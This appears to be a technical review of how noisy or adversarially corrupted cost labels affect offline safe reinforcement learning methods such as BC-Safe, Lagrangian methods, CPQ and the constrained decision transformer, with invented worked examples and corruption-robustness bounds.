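# Label noise and adversarial data corruption in offline safe reinforcement learning

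## Learning safe behaviour from recorded data, and how its labels go wrong

Offline safe reinforcement learning uses recorded behaviour to train a policy, a program that chooses actions. Each recorded step has a reward label, a number for how useful the step was, and a cost label, a number for how dangerous it was. The training procedure uses these labels to look for behaviour that earns a lot of reward while staying under a limit on cost. It has no other information about danger, so it treats wrong cost labels as correct.

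For *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026) recorded 5,000 trajectories, or complete episodes, of a simulated car in highway traffic. The policies driving the car had learned to ignore safety and drove aggressively. An automatic checker ended each episode the first time the car came within 0.2 units of another vehicle, and gave that moment a cost of 1 and every other moment a cost of 0. In one experiment, the researchers then flipped the safety label on a random fifth of the trajectories. As a result, some episodes that ended in a near-collision entered the training set with a cost of zero throughout, as if they were examples of good driving.

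Real driving records can lose dangerous events in much the same way, without anyone intending it. *Using Functional Classification to Enhance Naturalistic Driving Data Crash/Near Crash Algorithms*, a 2015 report from Virginia Tech, describes an automatic filter that searches driving logs for suspicious turning movements and passes them to people who check the video. The filter removes 42% of the invalid alarms and keeps 92% of crashes, but it keeps only 81% of near-crashes, so reviewers never see about one in five. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes a larger gap in the data that Tesla's cars send back. Tesla largely receives data only for crashes that set off an airbag or a similar explosive device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Cost labels built from that data alone would record most police-reported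 crashes as uneventful trips.

### The formal problem

The standard model of safe reinforcement learning is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule giving the probability of each next state, a distribution of starting states, a reward function and a cost function. For a trajectory τ of T steps, the return R(τ) is the sum of its rewards and the cost return C(τ) is the sum of its costs. A policy π counts as safe if its expected cost return satisfies

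$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa .$$

Here κ is the cost threshold, the largest expected cost return allowed. Among the policies that meet this constraint, the learner looks for the one with the highest expected return. This is the form of the problem that Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use for DSRL, the field's most used public benchmark. Other papers shrink later rewards and costs by a discount factor, which alters the arithmetic but not the problem.

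The constraint limits a policy's average cost return over trajectories. With κ = 20, a policy that incurs no cost in nine trajectories out of ten and a cost of 150 in the tenth has an expected cost return of 15, so it counts as safe. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a soft constraint, whereas a hard constraint must hold at every step. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, call a trajectory unsafe when its own cost return exceeds the threshold, so a safe policy can produce unsafe trajectories.

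"Offline" means that training uses a fixed dataset and collects no further data. Related terms are looser. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that "off-policy" methods learn from other policies' data but often gather more during training, and that "batch" learning may also mean collecting new data in rounds. Strictly offline training is attractive for safety because a half-trained car, for example, doesn't have to have collisions to learn about them.

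An offline learner cannot check a suspicious label by trying the action again. In ordinary reinforcement learning, if one bad reading makes a dangerous manoeuvre look harmless, the learner will repeat the manoeuvre, incur the cost, and raise its cost estimate. Xu and colleagues note that offline training lacks this correction, since no new data can contradict a mistaken estimate. The existing data may not help much either, because a dataset with continuous states seldom contains two visits to exactly the same state. In the setting that Gelo and colleagues study, whoever labelled the data is also no longer available to answer questions.

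However, repeating an action would only correct errors that vary between attempts. If a car's camera never detects motorcycles, the recorded cost would be zero in online learning too, no matter how often the car cut one off.

On benchmarks, the simulator supplies the cost labels. Xu and colleagues, for instance, used the torque that a simulated robot applied to its joints as the cost, to protect its motors. Outside the simulator, Haroon and Fleming argue, the cost function is hard to write down, yet existing methods need its value on every recorded transition. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) addresses the same problem by replacing the designed numbers with human judgements. People compare pairs of behaviours to provide information about reward, and judge behaviours safe or unsafe to provide information about cost. This removes the need for a formula,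 but the human judgements can also be wrong.

### How the main methods use the labels

Five families of method recur in the experiments on corrupted data, and they put the cost label to different uses.

Behaviour cloning uses supervised learning to imitate the recorded actions. BC-Safe applies it only to trajectories labelled safe.

Lagrangian methods replace the constraint with a penalty. They maximise return minus λ times cost return, raising the multiplier λ when the estimated cost return exceeds κ and lowering it when the estimate falls below κ. BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag add this penalty to BCQ and BEAR, two offline algorithms that keep the learned policy close to the recorded behaviour.

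Xu and colleagues proposed constraints penalized Q-learning (CPQ). It trains a network, called a cost critic, to predict the future cost of an action, and pushes the prediction above the allowed limit for actions unlike those in the dataset. The policy then gets credit for reward only where the predicted cost is within the limit.

*COptiDICE* (Lee, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) uses distribution correction, which weights each recorded step by how often the new policy would visit that state and action, divided by how often the dataset does. The weighted average of the recorded costs estimates the new policy's cost, and the method keeps a deliberately high version of that estimate under the threshold.

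The constrained decision transformer (CDT) treats control as sequence prediction. In *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) train a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the recorded actions from the preceding states and actions, a target return and a target cost return. At deployment, the operator sets a high return target and a low cost target, and can change the cost target without retraining.

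### Four ways in which corruption differs

Errors in reward labels change which policy looks best, while errors in cost labels change which policies look permissible. Lee and colleagues give a reason to worry more about cost. Errors in estimated reward may do no harm as long as the better action still ranks above the worse one, but the estimated cost is compared with a fixed threshold, so its absolute size matters. Their argument concerns estimation from a finite dataset, but it also applies to labels, since a systematic error in the labels passes into every estimate built on them.

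Label errors also differ in how much of a trajectory they affect. Flipping a verdict mislabels the whole trajectory. Gelo and colleagues also ran a milder experiment, in which they moved the stop label of each unsafe trajectory up to 15 steps earlier or later. The trajectory is still labelled unsafe, but the stop label is at the wrong moment.

Errors also differ in their cause. Label noise is unintentional and comes from sensors, logging or annotators. Adversarial corruption is chosen to do the most harm within some limit on the corruption rate ε, the fraction of the dataset that the attacker may alter. The literature does not use these terms consistently. Gelo and colleagues call their flipped verdicts "adversarial labels", but they picked the trajectories at random, so by the definition here their experiment tests label noise. A real adversary would have looked for the 20% of trajectories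 whose relabelling did the most damage. A guarantee against the worst possible corruption of 20% of the data also covers accidental errors in 20%, but surviving random flips is little evidence that a method would survive an attack.

Finally, a cost label can be too low, which makes a dangerous step or trajectory look safe, or too high, which makes a harmless one look dangerous. *OSIL* (2026), which infers cost from trajectories marked as undesirable, includes a test in which some of the marked trajectories were not high-cost. The DSRL benchmark has a noise filter that produces the opposite error, creating outlier trajectories in which dangerous behaviour is recorded with high return and low cost return.

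| Corruption | Label affected | Scale | Origin | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop label moved by up to 15 steps (Gelo and colleagues) | Cost | Step | Random | Hidden or invented, depending on direction |
| Verdict flipped on 20% of trajectories (Gelo and colleagues) | Cost | Trajectory | Random | Both |
| DSRL's outlier trajectories (Liu and colleagues) | Reward and cost | Trajectory | Fixed rule imitating noise | Hidden |
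| Harmless trajectories marked undesirable (*OSIL*) | Cost | Trajectory | Noise | Invented |

The outlier trajectories are not clearly random or adversarial corruption. Nobody selects the most harmful trajectories to relabel, but every error is in the harmful direction, which would not happen if labels were flipped at random.

### Why hidden danger is worse

Suppose that a method estimates the recorded cost perfectly and enforces the constraint on it exactly. Write b(π) for the label bias under a policy π, the expected recorded cost return minus the expected true one. Keeping the recorded cost at or below κ then amounts to

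$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[C(\tau)] \le \kappa - b(\pi),$$

with C(τ) now standing for the true cost return. If the labels hide danger, b is negative and the true limit rises above κ. Take κ = 20 and a sensor that misses 30% of dangerous steps, whatever the policy. A policy can then reach a true expected cost return of about 28.6 while its recorded cost stays at 20. The constraint looks satisfied, and any evaluation that relies on the same sensor will agree.

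If the labels mark safe behaviour as unsafe, b is positive. When these false alarms add 5 to the average trajectory's cost, the learner must keep the true cost at 15 or less. The policy remains safe but loses some return, because the learner has ruled out acceptable behaviour. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues describe the same asymmetry for estimation errors, where a small negative bias in the cost can make behaviour unsafe, while a positive bias makes it conservative.

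Labelling safe behaviour as dangerous is not always harmless. Enough of these false labels can make every policy appear to violate the constraint, leaving the formal problem without a solution. They can also penalise an action that prevents an accident. When NHTSA examined Cruise's driverless cars, it analysed 7,632 hard-braking events selected by thresholds such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was appropriate. Using such a flag as a cost label would penalise a car for braking in front of a pedestrian. If the dataset contained no examples of failing to brake, the learner would have no recorded cost of not braking to weigh against that penalty.

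It is harder to say how often real labels miss a danger. The best evidence comes from the images and laser scans used to train self-driving cars to detect objects, since a cost such as "distance to the nearest vehicle" depends on an accurate list of vehicles. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, found a truck within 25 metres of the self-driving car that the human annotators of a public Lyft dataset had left out. A cost function based on those annotations would have assigned no cost to the truck. In their experience, the most egregious errors were objects missed altogether. A participant in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) warned that underestimating an object's size also causes problems for collision avoidance.

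Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026), in *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, measured these omissions by having experts review images from established datasets. The original labels missed 41.5% of visible objects in KITTI and 11.1% in Cityscapes, both driving datasets. These figures overstate the danger, because many of the missing objects are small and the KITTI count includes regions that the original annotators had marked to be ignored. When the researchers compared the original labels with their own and kept only confident cases at least 40 pixels tall, the missing objects came to 2.4% of the original labels in KITTI and 3.6% in Cityscapes. Even a few per cent could matter if they include the truck 25 metres away. The study covers missing, misplaced and misclassified objects but not boxes drawn around nothing, so its results don't show whether missed hazards are more common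 than false ones.

Automatic recorders misclassify events as well as objects. In October 2023 a human-driven car threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which braked but still hit the pedestrian. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) states that the software misclassified the impact as a lateral collision and made the car pull over, dragging the pedestrian forward. A cost label derived from that classification would have been based on the wrong type of collision.

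### What does not count as a wrong label

A dataset can contain a lot of unsafe behaviour and still be labelled correctly. Xu and colleagues trained on an equal mix of steps from a safe policy and an unsafe one, all labelled with their true costs. DSRL can produce "tempting" datasets by removing high-return trajectories from the low-cost half of the range, so that most of the remaining high-return trajectories are unsafe. These datasets are hard to learn from, but their cost labels still show which behaviour is unsafe, whereas the labels on an outlier trajectory no longer do.

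Luck is harder to separate from error, because a single zero-cost trajectory looks the same in both cases. Suppose a driver overtakes on a blind bend and meets nobody. The cost of zero is correct, because nothing dangerous happened on that occasion. If one in ten such attempts meets an oncoming car, about ten of a hundred recordings will have a cost, and the average will give a fair picture of the risk. But if the sensor cannot detect oncoming cars, all hundred will show zero, and more data will not help. The CDT paper distinguishes noisy outliers from trajectories that owe their results to "lucky" starting conditions. The DSRL paper is less strict. It describes its relabelled trajectories as "lucky" ones in a task with random rewards and costs, although its filter produces them by overwriting the recorded returns of high-cost trajectories, which makes their labels wrong by the definitions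 used here.

Attacks on a finished policy are a separate subject from corrupted training data, but the similar vocabulary makes them easy to confuse. *Towards Robust and Safe Reinforcement Learning with Benign Off-policy Data* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) considers an adversary that slightly distorts what the agent observes after deployment. The true state of the world does not change, and the training data are clean; the paper uses "corrupted" for trajectories recorded under attack. One of the attacks selects the distortion that leads to the most cost. Another selects the distortion that leads to the most reward, which draws the policy into unsafe behaviour while its task performance still looks good. A policy trained on flawless labels can fail under either attack. Training a policy to withstand distorted observations does not correct false cost labels, and a policy that learned from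 such labels can be unsafe even when its observations are accurate.

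## How a wrong label changes the learned policy

The damage from a false cost label depends on the training method, and a small invented dataset makes it easy to calculate. The cost threshold κ is 20. Of the dataset's 1,000 trajectories, 400 are safe, with a mean cost return of 10, and 600 are unsafe, with a mean of 60. A logging fault relabels 60 of the unsafe trajectories with a cost return of 15 and a high return. It scales down the cost of every step in proportion, so the step costs still add up to the false total. Only 20 of the truly safe trajectories have a return as high as the relabelled ones.

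The dataset's mean cost falls only from 40 to 37.3, so someone checking the average would probably notice nothing. The update rules below come from the original papers, but all the numbers for this dataset are invented.

### Behaviour cloning on the safe trajectories

BC-Safe minimises the usual imitation loss, but only over trajectories whose recorded cost return Ĉ(τ) is at most κ:

$$-\sum_{\tau:\ \hat C(\tau)\le\kappa}\ \sum_{t}\log \pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

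The cost label affects only whether a trajectory passes the filter. Every trajectory that passes counts equally, whatever its return. In the invented dataset, 460 trajectories pass, and 60 of them (13%) are dangerous.

This may not be enough to break the formal constraint. A policy that reproduced the mixture exactly would have a true expected cost of (400 × 10 + 60 × 60)/460, or about 16.5, which is still below 20, although roughly one episode in eight would be dangerous. The fault would have to relabel more than 100 trajectories to push the average above the threshold. A real clone would not reproduce the mixture exactly, because it learns single actions and can drift from a cautious trajectory into a dangerous one.

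A safe-only filter can select trajectories by their source rather than their cost labels. Xu and colleagues trained their BC-Safe baseline on data generated by a known safe policy, so wrong cost labels could not affect the selection. Liu and colleagues, in the DSRL paper, select trajectories that satisfy the constraint. This works when the source of the data is unknown, but wrong labels can make the filter keep unsafe trajectories or discard safe ones.

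### How a cost critic spreads and dilutes an error

Lagrangian methods and CPQ both rely on a cost critic, written Q_c(s, a) for action a in state s. Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, describe a simple way to train one, called fitted Q evaluation. Each round computes a target for every recorded step,

$$y = c + \gamma\, Q_c\big(s', \pi(s')\big),$$

where c is the recorded cost, s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The round then fits a new critic to these targets by least squares, and the next round uses that critic to compute new targets.

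A label error spreads backward in time through the critic's targets. If the recorded cost of a step is too low, the first round of updates lowers the critic's prediction for that step. The second round lowers the prediction for the step before it, and so on. The error shrinks by a factor of γ with each step back, so with γ = 0.99, about 60% of it remains 50 steps earlier. Correctly labelled trajectories that lead into the affected state also get lower targets, because those targets include the critic's prediction for that state.

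The least-squares fit, by contrast, reduces the error. When the same state and action occur in several trajectories, the best-fitting prediction is the mean of their targets. If the 60 relabelled trajectories contain the same state-action pairs as the 540 unsafe trajectories that kept their correct labels, the estimated cost, ignoring the discount, is (540 × 60 + 60 × 15)/600 = 55.5 instead of 60.

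If the relabelled trajectories go through states that no other trajectory visits, there is nothing to average them with, and the estimate is 15. Most real datasets would fall in between, and the amount of dilution depends on how far the network generalises from one state to its neighbours.

### Lagrangian methods

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, write the usual update of the multiplier λ as

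$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + K\,(J_C - \kappa)\big),$$

where J_C is the policy's measured cost and K is a step size. Between updates the policy trains to maximise J − λJ_C, with J as its expected return. Stooke and colleagues worked online, so J_C came from episodes that the current policy had just run. Offline, J_C has to come from the dataset. Le and colleagues, for example, use the output of fitted Q evaluation. The update then drives the estimated cost to κ, and nothing in the loop measures the true cost.

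BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag use a variant that Stooke and colleagues designed to damp oscillations. It adds one term for the size of the current violation and another for any recent increase in cost. Both terms make λ respond faster, but they rely on the same cost estimate.

In the invented dataset, the outcome depends on whether the trajectories share states. If they do, the dangerous behaviour has an estimated cost of 55.5, which is still far above κ, so λ keeps rising while the policy behaves that way. If the policy can mix dangerous behaviour with cautious behaviour that has a cost of 10, it would settle at 20% dangerous episodes with correct labels and 22% with the false labels. At 22%, the true expected cost is 21.0, which slightly violates the constraint.

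If the relabelled trajectories visit states that no other trajectories visit, their estimated cost is 15. Imitating them then appears to keep the policy below the cost threshold, so λ falls towards zero and the policy can pursue their high return with little penalty, although its true cost would be 60.

The labels also affect the policy's objective directly. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) combines the reward and cost labels of each step into a single reward, r − λ(c − (1 − γ)κ), and passes it to an ordinary offline algorithm. Suppose the relabelled trajectories have a recorded return of 80 and ordinary safe ones have 50. If their true costs of 60 and 10 are used, any λ above 0.6 makes the safe trajectories preferable. If the relabelled trajectories' cost is recorded as 15 instead of 60, λ must exceed 6. The false label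 therefore raises the λ needed to favour the safe trajectories, while also lowering λ itself.

Chemingui and colleagues' practical algorithm chooses among a few fixed values of λ. It does not estimate the policy's cost separately, because such estimates are unstable and can carry errors from one round to the next. This removes one source of error, but the reward still includes the recorded cost.

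### CPQ's all-or-nothing test

CPQ replaces the gradual penalty with a test that an action either passes or fails. Xu and colleagues first train the cost critic by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Q_c - \mathcal{T}^{\pi}Q_c)^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The first term fits the critic to the targets described above, written 𝒯^π Q_c. The second, with weight α, is the upward push on unfamiliar actions, which come from a distribution ν. The reward critic Q_r then learns from the target

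$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbb{1}\big(Q_c(s',a')\le\kappa\big)\,Q_r(s',a')\big],$$

where the indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if the predicted cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises Q_r multiplied by the same indicator.

The second term of the cost critic's loss steers CPQ away from actions missing from the data. It does little about false labels, because relabelled actions are in the data. Training a second cost critic would not fix this. Xu and colleagues train two reward critics and use the lower prediction to avoid overestimating reward. They don't do the same for cost, since the lower of two cost predictions would tend to be an underestimate. Taking the higher one would guard against random differences between the critics, but not against false labels, because both critics would have learned from the same ones.

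Moderate errors in cost often don't change the result of CPQ's test. An estimate of 55.5 fails just as an estimate of 60 does, so in the shared-state case CPQ excludes the dangerous behaviour completely, whereas a Lagrangian method allows slightly too much of it. With a false label of 15, relabelled trajectories would have to make up eight-ninths of the data at a given state and action to pull an estimate of 60 down to the limit of 20, but only 44% if the true cost is 24.

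If a false label lets a dangerous action pass as safe, it also distorts the reward estimates. A correct label would make the indicator remove all reward after that action. Instead, the future reward counts in full and raises the value of every earlier action that leads there. Xu and colleagues prove that, after enough training, the policy's estimated cost stays within the limit. This still holds for the estimated cost when labels are false, but the true cost can be higher.

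### Why a threshold magnifies small errors

Suppose an error adds the same amount b to the estimated cost of every policy. For a fixed λ, this changes the Lagrangian objective by −λb for every policy, so the best policy stays the same. However, the error also adds an extra Kb to λ at each update, where K is the step size. In the CDT paper, Liu and colleagues list a step size of 0.003 for accumulated violations in their Lagrangian baselines. With that step size, an error of −5 would leave λ too low by 15 after 1,000 updates if the policy did not change. In practice the policy changes and settles where the estimated cost is 20 and the true cost is 25.

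Adding 5 to the return of every policy would do no harm, because their ranking would stay the same. A constant shift in costs can do harm when costs are compared with a fixed limit, as they are in CPQ. For example, two actions with true costs of 22 and 24 might both be over the limit, but subtracting 5 from each cost would let both pass.

Reward errors matter when they favour some behaviours over others, as the high returns on the relabelled trajectories do. Rescaling all rewards uniformly can also affect training. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required multiplier λ ten times larger. In their experiments, λ then took much longer to reach the right level. They largely removed the problem by rescaling the cost part of each training step to match the reward part.

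Errors in estimated cost seem to harm the learned policy even when the labels are correct. On the unmodified DSRL datasets, CPQ's average cost was 12.5 times the threshold on a task in which a simulated car has to reach buttons. Across nine driving tasks, its average cost was only 0.06 times the threshold, but it earned almost no reward. Liu and colleagues attribute such swings to inaccurate cost estimates, though they did not test this by varying the size of the estimation error.

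### Return-conditioned sequence models

CDT has no cost critic. For each step of a recorded trajectory, its two targets are the return still to come, R_t, and the cost still to come, C_t, and training minimises

$$-\log \pi\big(a_t \mid s_t, R_t, C_t, \text{preceding steps}\big),$$

with a small bonus for keeping the policy random. Researchers are still building on this design, for example in *CORMA* (2026), which handles several constraints at once. A false cost changes C_t for all earlier steps of the same trajectory, and it does so at full strength because there is no discount. It does not change the numbers for any other trajectory.

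Bayes' rule shows which behaviour an operator's request for a given return and cost brings up. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the formula for policies conditioned on returns, and Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, extend it to a pair of return and cost. With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network, the trained policy is

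$$\pi(a\mid s,R,C) = \beta(a\mid s)\,\frac{P(R,C\mid s,a)}{P(R,C\mid s)},$$

where β is the behaviour that generated the data. The fraction gives more weight to actions that were followed by the requested pair more often than average, according to the labels.

Suppose the operator of the invented system requests high return and a cost of about 15. The 60 relabelled trajectories and the 20 truly safe ones with high return match this request. So 75% of the matching trajectories are dangerous, although the relabelled ones make up only 6% of the dataset. If the 20 safe ones have a typical cost of 10, the average true cost of the group is 47.5. The 540 correctly labelled unsafe trajectories, which kept the critic's estimate at 55.5, do not offset the wrong labels here because their recorded costs are far from the requested cost.

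A check on how well the data support the request would also be misleading. Bai and colleagues prove a bound on how far the policy's results can differ from the requested ones. The bound grows with 1/α_F + 2, where α_F is a lower limit on how often the recorded behaviour achieves the requested pair. In the invented dataset, the fault raises that frequency from 2% to 8%, so this term falls from 52 to 14.5. The request then looks easier to meet, although most of the apparent support is false.

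#### Copies of the best trajectory

One of CDT's training steps can worsen the effect of wrong labels. Operators may request a combination of return and cost that no recorded trajectory achieves, such as a very high return at almost no cost, so Liu and colleagues generate extra training data for such requests. They draw a random cost limit and a return too high for that limit, find the trajectory with the highest return within the limit, and add a copy of it labelled with the numbers they drew. The network thus learns to respond to impossible requests with the best safe behaviour in the recorded data. On clean data, removing this step raised the average cost over five tasks from 0.72 to 1.54 times the threshold.

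The step uses the recorded costs to classify trajectories as safe or unsafe. If the limits range from 0 to 100 and a relabelled trajectory has the highest return in the dataset, the step will choose that trajectory for every limit of 15 or more. The policy would then learn the same dangerous behaviour from about 85 of every 100 copies.

Liu and colleagues anticipated the problem and suggested discarding any trajectory that accounts for an unusually large share of the copies. They also built a filter that divides the trajectories into a grid by return and cost and removes those in sparsely filled cells. The filter works if outliers are rare. In the invented dataset, the 60 relabelled trajectories outnumber the 20 safe ones in the same region, so the filter could remove the safe ones and keep the relabelled ones.

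#### Correction during use

After each step in deployment, CDT subtracts that step's cost from the remaining cost target. In the invented example, real costs build up four times as fast as in the relabelled records, so the policy uses up a target of 15 about a quarter of the way through the episode. From then on the network receives a target of zero or less, which no longer matches the relabelled trajectories at that stage, and it may act more cautiously. The other methods described here have no such correction after training.

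The correction depends on an accurate cost signal during deployment. If the faulty sensor is still in use, the episode will seem to be going as planned. The correction also comes too late when the danger is a single collision.

### Averaging and selecting

The same 60 false labels lead to very different true costs, depending on what each method does with them.

| Method | Treatment of the 60 relabelled trajectories | True expected cost (κ = 20) |
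|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | Mixed with 400 safe trajectories | 16.5 |
| CPQ, shared states | Averaged with 540 correct labels; fails the test | At most 20 |
| Lagrangian, shared states | Averaged with 540 correct labels | 21.0 |
| CDT, high return requested | Grouped with 20 safe trajectories | 47.5 |
| Lagrangian or CPQ, separate states | No correct labels to average with | Up to 60 |

These figures assume perfect learning and, for CDT, leave out the correction made during deployment. They suggest that averaging labels dilutes outliers, while selecting the data that looks best concentrates them, because outlier trajectories have the labels that the selection favors.

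*Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (Gong, Kumar and Varakantham, 2025) describes a method that takes the trajectories labelled safe, ranks them by return, and marks a top percentage as desirable. If some labels are wrong, choosing a smaller percentage can raise the share of dangerous trajectories among those marked desirable. In the invented dataset, 13% of all trajectories labelled safe are dangerous, compared with 26% of the top half by return and 52% of the top quarter.

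However, Gong and colleagues also train the policy to avoid undesirable trajectories, including every trajectory labelled unsafe. Where the 540 correctly labelled unsafe trajectories contain the same actions as the relabelled ones, they push the policy away from those actions. The method therefore selects trajectories, but it also uses some of the contrary evidence that CDT's request leaves out.

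Newer sequence models also combine the two approaches. *Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty based on learned reward and cost critics. In the shared-state case, a cost critic estimating 55.5 could discourage the actions that the request prompts. With separate states, the critic and the sequence model would make the same mistake. Bai and colleagues also add a cost penalty but give extra weight to trajectories with a good combination of return and cost, which would favour the outliers.

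After a critic averages the labels, policy training still selects the actions with the best estimates. Averaging therefore protects the policy only where enough correct labels remain to keep the estimated cost of dangerous actions high.

The same relabelled trajectories should therefore raise true cost more in more selective methods. The difference should be largest when few correctly labelled trajectories combine high return with low cost. If all 400 safe trajectories in the invented dataset had high returns, 13% of CDT's matching group would be dangerous, the same share as for BC-Safe.

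Behaviour cloning would allow a direct test, because researchers can change which trajectories are used without changing the training rule. They could clone all the trajectories labelled safe, then the top half by return, then the top quarter, and measure each policy's true cost in the simulator. They would have to repeat this with correct labels, since selection can raise costs on its own. In the CDT paper, cloning the trajectories closest to the best available return for their cost gave an average cost of 2.24 times the threshold on clean data, compared with 0.39 times for BC-Safe. The prediction would be wrong if relabelling raised the true cost of the policy cloned from the top quarter by no more than it raised the true cost of the policy cloned from the full set.

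Comparing critic-based methods with CDT could also refute the prediction, but only on data where the relabelled and honest trajectories are known to share states and actions. If the critic-based methods still lost more safety than CDT there, averaging would not be protecting them as expected. Without that check, a lack of overlap could explain almost any result. For example, Liu and colleagues found that CPQ deteriorated drastically on some DSRL tasks with outlier trajectories. That counts against the prediction if the outliers shared states with honest trajectories, and fits it if they did not.

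## What can be proved about learning from corrupted data

The calculations for the invented dataset assumed one particular fault, but proofs about corrupted data cover every fault up to a given size, including the most harmful one. Some apply to every possible learning method. Almost all of this work concerns rewards, with no limit on safety cost.

### The contamination model

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) adapts a model from robust statistics, the study of estimation from partly bad data. A clean dataset contains N recorded steps, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. An adversary inspects all N steps and replaces any fraction ε of them with arbitrary data. The learner receives the result without knowing which steps were replaced. Its shortfall is the true expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy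 it learns.

The corruption rate ε here is the fraction of steps the adversary can corrupt. In trajectories of 1,000 steps, a rate of 1% could let it falsify ten steps in every trajectory, enough to erase the record of each collision. Other papers define the rate differently, so 1% can mean quite different amounts of damage. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) lets the attacker alter a fraction of the recorded comparisons between trajectories, and *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) also applies the corruption model to preference data.

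### A limit on every method

Zhang and colleagues work with linear Markov decision processes. A known list of d numbers, φ(s, a), describes each state and action, and both the average reward and the transition probabilities are linear in it:

$$\mathbb{E}[r\mid s,a]=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta,\qquad P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s').$$

The learner has to estimate θ and μ from the data. If the problem is small enough to write as a table, each state-action pair can have its own entry, and d is then the number of pairs.

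Zhang and colleagues prove that for any method, there is a problem with episodes of H steps on which the method's shortfall is, with substantial probability, at least on the order of dHε, or dε per step.

A table with 100 state-action pairs shows why. The rarest pair makes up at most 1% of the data, so with ε = 0.1% the adversary can alter a tenth of its records. Changing the rewards in those records from 0 to 1 raises the pair's average by 0.1, which is dε. Suppose another action in the same state truly earns 0.05 more than the rare one. After the attack, it appears to earn 0.05 less. The data would look the same if nobody had tampered with them and the rare action really were better, so whichever action the learner chooses, it loses 0.05 per step in one of the two cases. Collecting more data does not help, because the number of records the adversary can alter grows in proportion.

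An adversary that can corrupt 1% of the records (ε = 1%) can rewrite every record of the rarest state-action pair. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robustness is impossible in general once the dimension d reaches 1/ε. The best methods for estimating a single mean from corrupted data have errors that do not grow with the dimension. Reinforcement learning is much harder because the learner has to estimate many averages from one dataset, and the adversary can concentrate all its changes on one of them.

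The argument still works if the adversary can change only reward labels and knows how the experimenter collected the data but has not seen the records. The known limit for online learning is lower. *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (2021) proves a limit of ε/(2(1 − γ)), where γ is the discount factor. This limit does not depend on d.

The construction also applies to costs. An adversary could lower the average recorded cost of a rare action, and dangerous actions are often rare in data from careful operators. If close overtaking makes up 0.5% of the recorded steps, an ε of 0.5% is enough to make all of it look harmless.

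The harm from corruption also depends on the size of the labels. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) proves that an error of order √ε can be unavoidable even in a problem with only one state and one action. Rare, large values can produce an error of this size. Suppose an event has a cost of 10 and happens 1% of the time, so the average cost is 0.1. An adversary who can corrupt 1% of the labels (ε = 1%) can reduce that average to zero. If the event's cost were 1, the same corruption would change the average by only 0.01.

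### Robust value iteration

Least-squares value iteration works backward from the last step of an episode, fitting a linear formula at each step to predict the reward plus the estimated value of the next state. It then picks the action with the highest prediction and uses that prediction as the state's value when fitting the previous step. A few extreme records can greatly change a formula fitted by ordinary least squares, so Zhang and colleagues instead use robust regression, whose error stays bounded when a fraction ε of the points is arbitrary.

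How well this works depends on how thoroughly the data cover the possible behaviour. Zhang and colleagues measure coverage by ξ, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over the dataset. In the table case, ξ is just the rarest pair's share of the data. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with reward noise no larger than H, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{H^{5/2}\,\mathrm{poly}(d)}{\xi\sqrt{N}}+\frac{H^{3}\varepsilon}{\xi}.$$

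The first term is ordinary sampling error, which goes to zero as N grows, while the second remains however much data there is. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, the second term is at least H³dε, which matches the lower bound in d and ε but is larger by a factor of H².

That factor is very large for long episodes. With H = 1,000, d = 100 and the best possible coverage, the second term is 10¹¹ε, while the return cannot exceed 1,000. The guarantee is therefore uninformative unless ε is below about 10⁻⁸, or one corrupted step in a hundred million. The method might do far better in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

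### Why the learner must know ε

Most real datasets do not cover every kind of behaviour, so Zhang and colleagues subtract a penalty from the estimated value of actions that the data covers poorly. In the tabular case, the part of the penalty due to corruption is about H√(ε/ν), where H is the largest possible return, ε is the corrupted fraction of the data, and ν is the action's share of the data. If ε is 0.01% and the action makes up 1% of the records, this part of the penalty is a tenth of the largest possible return.

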